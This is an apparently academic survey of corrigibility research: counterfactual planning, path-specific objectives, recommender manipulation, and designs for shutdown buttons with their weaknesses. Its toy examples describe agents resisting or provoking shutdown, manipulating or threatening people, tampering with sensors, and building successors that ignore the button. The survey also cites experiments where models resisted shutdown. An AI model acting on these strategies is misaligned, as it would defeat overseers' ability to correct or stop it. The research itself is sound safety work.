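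1. Draw a diagram of the learning world, including the agent's records.
2. Draw a planning world that copies the environment, and add the agent's decisions and rewards.
3. Find every path to value that passes through X, and break it by deleting arrows or making them start somewhere else.
4. Write down how the real agent uses the two diagrams.

For the terminal, the third step replaces the arrows from the terminal's future contents to the rewards with arrows from its present contents. The agent can still change the terminal in the planning world, but it gains no reward by doing so.

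A designer can always carry out the third step by deleting all the rewards, but the agent is then indifferent to everything, and its reward function no longer affects what it does. Holtman sees the real difficulty as choosing alterations that keep the agent's behaviour as useful as possible.

Even with the well-chosen alteration, the agent doesn't prepare for a change to its reward function that it knows is coming. Suppose it knows that its owners plan to switch from paperclips to staples tomorrow. It will still use up all the wire today, because in its planning world nobody will ever reward it for staples. Tomorrow it will accept the new function at once, because its next planning world will start from whatever the terminal then contains.

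Holtman had earlier produced exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to the reward function, a correction like those in Armstrong's indifference methods. He prefers the altered diagram because it makes it easy to see why the agent leaves the terminal alone. Effective disbelief works only if the agent can't influence X, but the altered diagram works even though the agent can influence the terminal and may know exactly how.

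### Why the learned model stays accurate

Holtman judges the learning system only by how closely L matches the environment's real dynamics. The reward function and the alterations play no part in that test. When somebody uses the terminal, the agent records it as an ordinary event and has nothing to explain away, unlike the AI that had to believe the president was dead.

The design has more in common with Dewey's agent, which learned normally and flipped the variable before acting. But Dewey's agent changed a fact about the past, so it misread everything around it. The terminal agent starts each planning world from the actual present and changes only how future events will affect its reward.

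Some of Holtman's other suggestions are closer to flipping. If the planning world is a readable list of objects, the designers could add a strong barrier around the agent's computer to the list, without paying to build a real one. They could also give the people in the planning world powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. An agent that plans in such a world could make mistakes of the Paris kind, for example by relying on the barrier to protect the computer from a flood.

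An accurate record doesn't guarantee an accurate L, because L has to predict the results of actions the agent has never taken. Holtman gives the example of a giant table that lists which state followed which. It fits the record perfectly but ignores the agent's actions. A learning system will usually avoid such models if it favors compact explanations and the agent sometimes acts at random.

This problem is acute for the oracle, because it plans in a world where people always see a blank screen, which in reality they never do. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, since they learned no more about the current question than they would have from a blank screen.

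### Indirect incentives

Holtman concedes that breaking the paths through X removes only the *direct* incentive to control it. The terminal agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal, but it could still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. He proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping the factory well supplied with scrap, so that the agent always has an easier source of metal.

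The people in the planning world cause a stranger problem, because nothing they type into their terminal affects what the agent is rewarded for. Holtman describes simulations from his earlier work in which they end up physically attacking the agent. An agent that foresees this may prepare for an attack that people with a working terminal would have no reason to make. Christiano's objection about panicking people applies here too, although random events aren't the cause this time. Holtman warns that arming the people in the planning world could make this particular agent more dangerous.

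Sensors are another weak point. If the reward depends on a paperclip counter, the agent can get more reward by tampering with the counter. Holtman proposes capping the reward per step, which limits the agent's total reward to some amount B. He also proposes putting alarms around the counter, with a penalty of 200B for setting them off. A tampering plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection is then worth at most B − 0.01 × 200B = −B. But a penalty that large gives the agent a reason to build defences around the alarmed area, which could endanger bystanders.

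He builds his stop button the same way and finds indirect incentives there too. In his experience, cleanly removing one incentive soon reveals others that are less likely and less direct. He considers this progress because each is a smaller problem that somebody can work on separately.

### Incentives to control a variable

Holtman took the idea of a path to value from research on *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for an agent's decisions and utilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to define when an agent has a reason to control something. Write X_d for the value X would have if the agent's decision were d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

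E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where everything except X and its effects stays as the optimal policy leaves it. Informally, the agent would care which d it chose even if the choice acted on its utility only through X.

This definition requires that controlling X be both useful to the agent and possible. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but can't bring it about. An older definition required only that control be useful, so it counted the resignation as something the program had an incentive to influence.

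Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. A designer can therefore check whether the incentive is possible without knowing any probabilities. The test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, though, and it can give the wrong answer if the diagram's arrows are wrong.

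An incentive also differs somewhat from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether an agent following an optimal policy would gain or lose by controlling the variable.

The content recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, discussed earlier as a safety argument with a hidden flaw, comes from Everitt and colleagues. If it were rewarded for actual clicks, the posts it chose could affect its reward by changing users' opinions. Predicting clicks from the users' original opinions breaks that causal path. Let X = 0 if the users' opinions are what they would have been without the recommendations, and X = 1 if the recommendations have changed them. The system chooses posts as if X = 0.

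Holtman worked through an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender picks five posts to offer one after another, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a post about cats with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but it converts them, and they click every panda post after it.

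| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks, supposing X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | **0.97** |
| Five panda posts | **2.00** | 0.66 |

The ordinary recommender shows pandas, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. The altered one calculates as if each panda post had a 40% chance regardless of how many came before it, so it shows cats. It gives up half the clicks it could have had, as intended.

The system can still change a user's opinions, for instance when every available post would change the user's mind about something. The calculation also needs a model of each user's original opinions that earlier recommendations haven't distorted. Training that model on a single post per user would avoid that distortion, but Holtman notes that it would leave far less data to learn from.

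### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this treatment for the *delicate* parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate actions can easily do harm through it. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its users should have. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid anyone to influence it on purpose.

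Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They have no way to prove that a state is stable and call this an open challenge.

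Their *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effect on the reward along every path except those through the delicate state. If a is the action, ā a default action and X the delicate state, then up to a constant

score(a) = E[U if the agent does a, but X develops as it would have after ā]

The designers have to estimate how X would develop after ā. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how X normally changes, or hold X at its present value. Holding it fixed is the crudest method and is suitable only if X would not have changed much.

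A small example shows how the fixed version behaves. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one, and the agent can barge them into the river. The delicate state is the person's position. In the last column, Farquhar and colleagues deduct 11 for barging, a penalty none of the agents knows about.

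| Agent | What it does | Average reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent evaluates each action as if the person will stay where they are. Barging therefore appears useless, and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, for instance because of a random action, the agent sees that the short path is clear and takes it. Like Holtman's agent with a new reward function, it responds to a change that it had no reason to cause. (Whether it ought to stroll past someone in a river is another matter.)

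Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks learned to predict what users would click, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Clicking made users more likely to return, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated interests as delicate but allowed the networks to influence loyalty, since a good service should earn it. They then changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, basing it on the interests users would have had without the network's influence. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

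All three ways of estimating those interests slowed the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Simulating a default policy, which here recommended articles at random, did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as it did under ordinary training.

Tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like what they are shown. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topic more often. Because tastes aren't stable, removing the incentive only slows the damage. The simulation also makes the method easier to apply, since the researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change and could calculate the alternative exactly.

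Outside a simulation, experiments can't in general determine these scores for effects that extend beyond one time step. Suppose a good post brings a user back tomorrow. The score should include the clicks from that visit but exclude the effect of the extra posts on the user's opinions. Calculating it therefore requires both the clicks the user makes after coming back and the opinions the same user would have had without coming back. No one can observe both, so designers have to make assumptions about how they are related.

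### When the protected variable shares information

Armstrong and Gorman found a problem that arises even when the diagram is correct. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and its goal is to get them to spend money on weapons. Players who lose to an expert with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was the reason they lost, and buy it. The designers want to stop this, so they have the AI predict purchases as if the match had left the player's ranking of the weapons unchanged. Let X = 0 if the ranking is unchanged and X = 1 if the match has altered it.

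The player first has a choice between a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom, which is equally good but flashier and more expensive. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy one changes the ranking. Once the original ranking is restored, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The method works here because the AI has nothing to gain from the manipulation.

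Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Players who watch an expert use a mace also begin to learn to fight with one.

| Opponent's weapon | Ranking | Skill learned | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | unchanged (X = 0) | sword | longsword |
| Mace | favours the mace (X = 1) | mace | mace |
| Mace, supposing X = 0 | unchanged | mace | never observed |

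The AI has to fill in the last row from the first two. If it has learned that the *ranking* decides the purchase, it predicts a longsword, as the designers hoped. But the data fit equally well with the idea that the *skill* decides, because skill has been a good stand-in for ranking in every match the AI has seen. An AI that has learned this predicts a mace, so it goes on matching new players against experts with maces, as if nobody had altered its objective.

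With more data, the AI may find a few players who faced the mace and kept their original ranking, but they are unlikely to be typical. One might be an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did. It would be conditioning on X = 0 when the designers wanted an intervention, and conditioning on a rare event usually selects unusual cases.

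Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even with no incentive to control it. They changed their term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating X on purpose. He seems right about the mace. The AI picks that opponent because it predicts a more expensive purchase, and in reality the changed ranking may cause the purchase.

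*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a retitled 2025 revision of Carey and colleagues' paper, adds a separate concept for side effects. A variable has an *impact incentive* if the agent will affect it "intentionally or otherwise", and this concept has its own graphical test. Designers could use the test to see that the ranking is still at risk after they have cut its path to the reward, but the test doesn't determine which row of the table the AI should believe.

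Holtman responded by redrawing the diagram. He added an arrow from skill to ranking to make their connection explicit, and kept a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, since an opponent might, for example, steal all the player's possessions, which the player would then have to replace. Once skill appears in the diagram, designers can protect it in the same way as the ranking. Each further variable they protect leaves the AI less able to raise purchases, and if they protect enough of them, choosing opponents at random would work about as well.

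This is a partial answer, as Holtman claims, but the ambiguity can shift to the remaining arrow. In the data, players who face a mace always buy one, so an AI that must ignore both ranking and skill can still attribute the purchase to the match itself. Better data would help more than another arrow. If the game taught some players to use a mace in a tutorial, without a humiliating defeat, the AI could learn whether skill alone leads players to buy maces.

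Armstrong and Gorman suggest using a random future event instead, since it shares no information with anything the agent can currently affect. That suits an oracle's message, which a device can erase at random, but it is hard to see how a device could erase a player's opinion of a mace.

### What the designers have to know

The two methods are similar, though they use different terms. Holtman treats the diagram for the altered recommender as a planning world, and his terminal agent keeps the reward function at its present value, much like the fixed version of a path-specific objective. Both methods need a labelled variable X and a list of every path through X by which the agent's decisions could affect its reward. Counterfactual planning also needs a learned model that gives sensible predictions in the altered world, while a path-specific objective needs an estimate of how X would have developed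 without the agent's influence.

How hard it is to alter the world model correctly depends mostly on which variable is changed. Holtman's terminal sends a digital signal along a wire that the designers installed, so they know where the signal enters the agent and what it affects. Everitt and colleagues say more generally that causal relationships often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. But nobody designed the way opinions form, and Farquhar and colleagues list discovering the causal diagram and measuring beliefs among the unsolved difficulties of their method.

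Different mistakes about the structure cause different problems. If the diagram leaves out a path, the agent keeps an incentive that its designers believe they have removed, as with the user model fitted to past clicks. If the diagram includes a path that doesn't exist, cutting it does no direct harm, but the designers may give up useful behaviour to protect something that was never at risk. If they are wrong about how X would have changed on its own, the agent plans around outdated values of X. For example, a recommender that holds a twelve-year-old's tastes fixed will still choose posts to suit those tastes years later.

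## The shutdown button as a test case

A shutdown button is a harder case than an oracle's message. Let X = 1 if somebody presses the button and X = 0 otherwise. The agent should plan its work as though X = 0 but stop when X = 1. The value of X depends on people the agent can influence. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, cite several recent experiments in which leading AI models resisted shutdown in toy settings.

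Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study the button because shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, and they list five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It does nothing to prevent a press.
3. It does nothing to bring one about.
4. Any machines or programs it builds also obey the button.
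5. Otherwise, it does its task as well as it can.

They also want a corrigible agent to repair a broken button, or at least report it, which is more than leaving the button alone.

Soares and his co-authors reject the idea of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would then look for ways to influence people that the definition of "deceiving" doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that never has a reason to interfere.

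### Paying the agent to accept a press

Suppose the designers pay the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. In this invented example, the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. By doing its task slightly worse, so that it is worth only 9, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
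|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

If the reward for being shut down is too high, an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately do something harmful so that people press it.

The reward of 10 works only while the agent expects 10 from its task. Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment vary, building on the indifference that Armstrong had described with his detonator. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal task, U_S the one for shutting down, and a the agent's action before anybody has had a chance to press. The agent receives

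U = U_N if X = 0

U = U_S + f(a) if X = 1

where f(a) = E[U_N | X = 0, a] − E[U_S | X = 1, a]

The first term of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second takes away what it expects to get for shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, f(a) is a fixed number, so the agent can only do better by raising U_S, which means shutting down. Before then, the two cases are worth the same on average, and so

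E[U | a] = E[U_N | X = 0, a]

In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth 9. The agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

It won't pay anything to keep the button useful either. Suppose the agent is writing software for the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop when somebody presses the button costs 0.01 of U_N. If they don't stop, U_S is 1,000 lower after a press. But f then rises by 1,000 to make up the difference, so the agent saves the 0.01 and writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss. (Requirement 1 is also less simple than it looks, since cranes that freeze in mid-lift may endanger the people below.)

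### What would have happened without a press

The formula *conditions* on X = 0, which creates a second problem that Soares and colleagues illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can either watch or build a small arm that presses the button after tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | X = 0, a] is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects 10 in compensation. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

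With worse odds, the agent would take wild gambles and arrange to shut itself down after every result except the best one. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button. It also has a reason to change people who would shut it down after what it considers very good news, so that they leave it running.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. If the designers replace E[U_N | X = 0, a] with E[U_N | do(X = 0), a], the coin stays fair in the calculation whether or not the agent builds an arm, so building one would only waste materials.

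Jessica Taylor's forum post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* simulates this intervention with a three-sided die. With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same probability, it forces the button down, and otherwise it does nothing. The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility is

U = q × U_N if the mechanism holds the button up

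U = (1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism forces it down

U = 0 otherwise

Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in the worlds that count, so the agent has no reason to do either. When q is one half, the agent serves both utility functions equally until it sees the button, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions. It also has some reason to build cranes that stop. When q is close to 1, that reason nearly disappears and the agent resembles the compensated one.

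Taylor's first problem is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the counterfactual worlds it uses to evaluate actions, the button's position is independent of whether people want to press it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they want to press it, and somebody offers the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 50 if they want to press it but the button stays up. If money is equally useful for both goals and q is one half, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 1.5, even though the bet almost never pays in reality.

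The second problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer, resembles Christiano's objection about panicking people. If the shutdown button doesn't work, people will try something else, such as bombs, so the agent has a reason to manipulate them beforehand. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

Conditioning doesn't have this second problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the task is worth 10, and anyone who wants the agent to stop presses the button, then destroys its work with bombs if nothing happens. Talking people out of using bombs subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff, and the arm subtracts 0.1.

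| Choice | Value given X = 0 | Value under do(X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | **5** |
| Build the arm | **9.9** | 4.9 |
| Leave people free to use bombs | **10** | 9 |
| Talk them out of it | 9.5 | **9.5** |

If the agent conditions on X = 0, it infers that nobody wanted a stop, so nobody reaches for a bomb. If it intervenes with do(X = 0), 10% of people still wanted a stop and found that the button didn't work. The agent chooses wrongly about the arm when it conditions and about the bombs when it intervenes. Taylor traces both problems to an agent that ignores nearly all of the actual probability, and she was unsure whether any indifference method could avoid them.

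### When the agent has the wrong goal

People are most likely to need the button when the agent's goal is wrong. One argument is that an agent unsure about its goal will obey a stop order. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the agent doesn't know what the human values and treats the human's orders as evidence of those values. An order to stop suggests that continuing would do harm, so the agent has a reason to comply.

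In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives such an AI a programming error. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it believes that action is worth more than 1 either way. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

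Carey then adds a shutdown button in several ways:

| Design | Best average the human can get |
|---|---|
| The AI may ignore the button | negative |
| The program forces the AI to obey | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but the AI can avoid the place where the button works | negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| As above, with compensation, and avoiding the button costs the AI a little | 0.9 |
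| As above, with compensation, and avoiding the button gains the AI a little | negative |

The human gets 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, then shuts down before it does any harm. A large reward for shutting down makes the working AI shut down too, and the human gets nothing.

In the last two designs, the AI gets whatever it would have expected to earn from the moment it reached the button. The result then depends on a trivial cost or gain. For example, if the AI found another use for the button's parts, that small benefit would be enough to make it avoid the button. The agent with the cranes has the same weakness.

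The designers could set the compensation so that the AI always values avoiding shutdown and accepting it equally. But then nothing determines which the AI chooses. If the human breaks the tie, the AI has to defer whenever its action could affect the chance of a shutdown, so there is little point in making it autonomous.

Carey concludes that a button of last resort shouldn't depend on the rest of the program being free of errors. He would like a small module that people can verify and that can override the AI's actions. The AI should have no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it, even if its reward function is wrong. The toy games don't show how to provide that slight reason.

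### Planning as if the button had no effect

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman uses his planning worlds to design a stop button. The real agent has a mode that switches from "go" to "stop" when somebody presses the button, and the agent then takes no further action. The mode also switches to "stop" after a fixed time, or when the agent expects to earn a suspiciously large amount of reward. This last trigger is there in case the agent becomes powerful too quickly for people to react.

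All three are missing from the planning world. People there can press the button, but the agent carries on, so it gains nothing directly by preventing a press. Arranging one after a bad coin toss doesn't help it either.

In Holtman's design, the reward function belongs to the agent in the planning world, and the real agent only copies that agent's actions. He therefore rejects the objection that an intelligent agent would notice that the real button gets in the way of its reward and remove it. He is right about the design, but he acknowledges that the real agent could still damage the button for some unrelated purpose, because its learned model is wrong, or through a random exploratory action. He says that no technique can reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

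The indirect incentives are more troubling. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help. The planning world includes realistic people, who are more likely to give in if they can't reach a stop button. The agent may therefore plan to block the button first. Holtman answers that its supervisors must always reach the button before the agent can block it, and the agent must expect them to. If the agent finds a plan that would probably succeed, the limit on expected reward may stop it in time, but Holtman admits that the limit may fail.

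A 2021 forum proposal placed the intervention earlier, on whether people *want* to press the button. The AI would have one goal if they want to and another if they don't, and would evaluate each goal with that preference fixed in advance. The AI would then gain nothing by frightening people into pressing the button or charming them out of it.

A critic in the comments imagined a system that instead learns from such training to start up, scare people and watch what they do. It then pursues the shutdown goal if they reach for the button and the other goal if they don't. The proposer replied that the intervention on people's wishes applies all the time, but the critic answered that the AI could still work out which case it was in from how people react. The critic seems right, and the problem matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a system that has learned to read people's reactions could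 behave quite differently from one that has learned to respect their wishes. The proposer also granted that the AI could build a second AI with no connection to the button. Preventing this would require a separate measure of the AI's impact on the world.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong worked on the learning rule instead. As Cullen and colleagues summarise it, they suggested training agents with a *safely interruptible* algorithm, such as Q-learning or a modified version of Sarsa. Both algorithms learn a number Q(s, a) for how good it is to take action a in state s. After the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, each algorithm moves that number towards a target (leaving out any discount for later rewards):

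- Q-learning: r + the highest value of Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose a robot earns 10 for working in the east wing of a building and 6 for working in the west wing. On half of its visits to the east wing, supervisors override it and send it home, which earns it 0. Sarsa learns that going east is worth 5 on average, so the robot goes west and avoids its supervisors. Q-learning values going east at 10 because it uses the best action available there, which is still to work. One can modify Sarsa to learn from the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one its supervisors forced on it.

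The Q-learning robot keeps going east and earns 5 per visit, although it could earn 6, because it has learned the values for a world in which nobody interrupts it. It learns these values only if an interruption replaces its action. If supervisors take out the battery instead, the robot ends up in a state where it can earn nothing, and it will learn to avoid that state. Neither algorithm gives the robot a reason to keep the button working.

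### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

The compensated agent builds cranes that ignore the button because it gives no weight to how well they shut down. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal* puts two subagents inside the AI to correct this. The first maximises U_N under do(X = 0), and the second maximises U_S under do(X = 1). They must agree on every action, and if they don't, the AI takes a default action. With invented numbers, the choice of cranes might look like this:

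| Plan | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Cranes that ignore the button | 10 | −50 |
| Cranes that stop after a press | 9.99 | 1 |

The second subagent vetoes the first kind of crane, so they agree on the second kind. Each is also willing to bet all its influence on the button. The first is certain that nobody will press it, so it promises the second full control if somebody does. The second is certain that somebody will press it, so it makes the opposite promise. Once the time for pressing the button has passed, whichever subagent was right takes full control. If people can press the button at any of several times, the AI needs one subagent for each time and one more for "never".

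Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the AI won't manipulate the button. A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* described three equally likely cases:

- Somebody presses the button, and both utilities are 0.
- Nobody presses it, and both are 0.
- The AI gains control of the button, with U_N = 6 and U_S = −6.

If the AI presses the button in the third case, the first subagent expects 0 given X = 0 and the second expects −3 given X = 1. If it leaves the button up, they expect 3 and 0. Both therefore want it left up, but this calculation conditions on X. If they use do(X = 0) and do(X = 1) instead, neither subagent believes that the AI's choice can affect the button, so neither gains anything. The commenter accepted this.

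Other objections remain:

- The AI will make losing bets with outsiders, as in Taylor's first problem. One commenter suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs that only trades with the other two, but couldn't say whether it would give the AI a reason to influence the button.
- Neither subagent would veto removing the button, since each is certain of its position anyway. The hope is that the first won't bother to remove it.
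- The second subagent expects an early shutdown, so it might veto investments that pay off later. The reply was that this depends on how the designers write U_S.
- If the default is to do nothing, U_S has to rank something above doing nothing, or the second subagent will veto everything.

Wentworth and Lorell also say that the AI wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators as a side effect.

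In the same discussion, Wentworth disputed whether Holtman's 2019 paper had already solved the problem of successors. The test case was a machine that makes petrol cars until somebody presses the button, then switches to electric ones. Wentworth predicted that Holtman's agent would prefer a machine that makes petrol cars forever, because until the button is pressed the agent plans as though it will always pursue its current goal. A commenter answered that the agent has no preference between the two kinds of successor, and that in Holtman's simulation it doesn't build the kind that ignores the button.

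The 2021 stop button seems open to Wentworth's objection. In the world the agent plans in, people can still press the button, and a press would stop any crane that obeys it but not the agent. The agent would therefore expect more reward from cranes that don't obey the button. If nobody could press the button in that world, the agent would expect the same reward from both kinds of crane.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

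The compensation formula has to keep two values exactly equal. If the agent's preferences are *complete*, any small improvement to a longer life upsets that balance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind one of Thornley's theorems about this, including that preferences are transitive, that the agent plans by working backwards from its last decision, and that it cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Under these assumptions, many agents will favour preventing shutdown because they think they can do more good if they stay on.

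Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

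Thornley compares this to ice cream. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of utility allows this, because both kinds of mint would have to equal pistachio. But if the mint had raisins in it, Thornley would choose pistachio. A POST-agent never comes to prefer a life of one length to a life of another, however much either is improved or worsened.

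In the real world, an agent chooses between gambles over many possible lives. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies what he calls *Neutrality+*. If two actions leave a chance of the same finite set of lengths l, the agent prefers the one with the higher value of

Σ_l u(a | l)

where u(a | l) is the expected utility of action a given length l. This is ordinary expected utility without the probabilities of the lengths.

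Suppose an agent earns 10 if people shut it down tonight and 20 if they let it run until tomorrow, with a 50% chance of each. It can give up 1 to cut the chance of a shutdown tonight to 1%. An ordinary agent compares an expected 15 with 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 19 = 18.9, and accepts. A neutral agent ignores the probabilities, compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 9 + 19 = 28, and declines. Both agents choose the same way whether they want paperclips or money for their user, so the method might work even if training gives the agent the wrong goal.

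But u(a | l) conditions on the length, so the agent may again gain from the trick with the arm. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of winning 10, and people decide when to shut it down without regard to the result. A short life and a long one are then worth 1 each, for a total of 2. If the agent builds an arm that shuts it down early whenever it loses, the short life is worth 0 and the long one 10, for a total of 10. The proposed defence is that the agent won't give anything up to hide such tricks from people who might shut it down, so they should notice them easily. This defence is plausible if people respond to the trick by shutting the agent down. If they would only remove the arm, the agent has a reason to hide it.

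Incomplete preferences also may not last. A series of trades can lead an agent with incomplete preferences to pay for something it could have had for free, so it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his answer only requires that the agent can do it.

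### Training experiments

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators place them in the same small environment many times and pay less for lives of a length they have already chosen often. The agents can't see or remember their earlier choices, so the only way to vary the length is to choose at random. In the i-th run, the reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where n is how often the agent has chosen this length before, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a life of this length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's choice in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05.

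Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that each learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with new designs. In their example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. It should press the button half the time and take the most valuable coin it can reach whether or not it presses. Cullen and colleagues also gave a language model such choices as written questions with five options.

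They measured *neutrality* by how random the choice of length was and *usefulness* by the share of the available coins the agent collected, given that length. In the example, a perfect agent scores 1 on both. Networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. These networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because acting at random reduced overfitting. The language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

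This measure of usefulness leaves out what the agent loses by choosing a short life. In the example, a perfect agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary one could collect 4 every time. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, since an agent that always took the 4 would prefer longer lives. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but a high score on these grids doesn't show that they are.

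An agent that chooses at random between two lengths might also still accept a loss to avoid shutdown. Thornley needs further conditions to rule this out, and the neutrality and usefulness scores don't measure whether an agent meets them. Cullen and colleagues describe their results as early evidence and give priority to experiments in larger, more realistic environments.

Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, so it doesn't require the agent to repair the button or make its successors obey. The table compares the designs on the main requirements.

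| Design | Prevents a press | Provokes a press | Keeps the button and successors working | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | If the reward is too low | If it is too high | No guarantee | May shut down for the reward |
| Compensation, conditioning on X = 0 | If one would follow good news | After bad news | No | Wild gambles |
| Compensation, do(X = 0) | No, but manipulates people who might use other means | No | Only if shutdown also has weight | Bad bets |
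| Holtman's stop button | Perhaps, in order to coerce people | No direct reason | No | Plans for work it may never finish |
| Fixing people's wish to press (2021) | No, if it learns the intended rule | No, if it learns the intended rule | No | Uncertain in unfamiliar situations |
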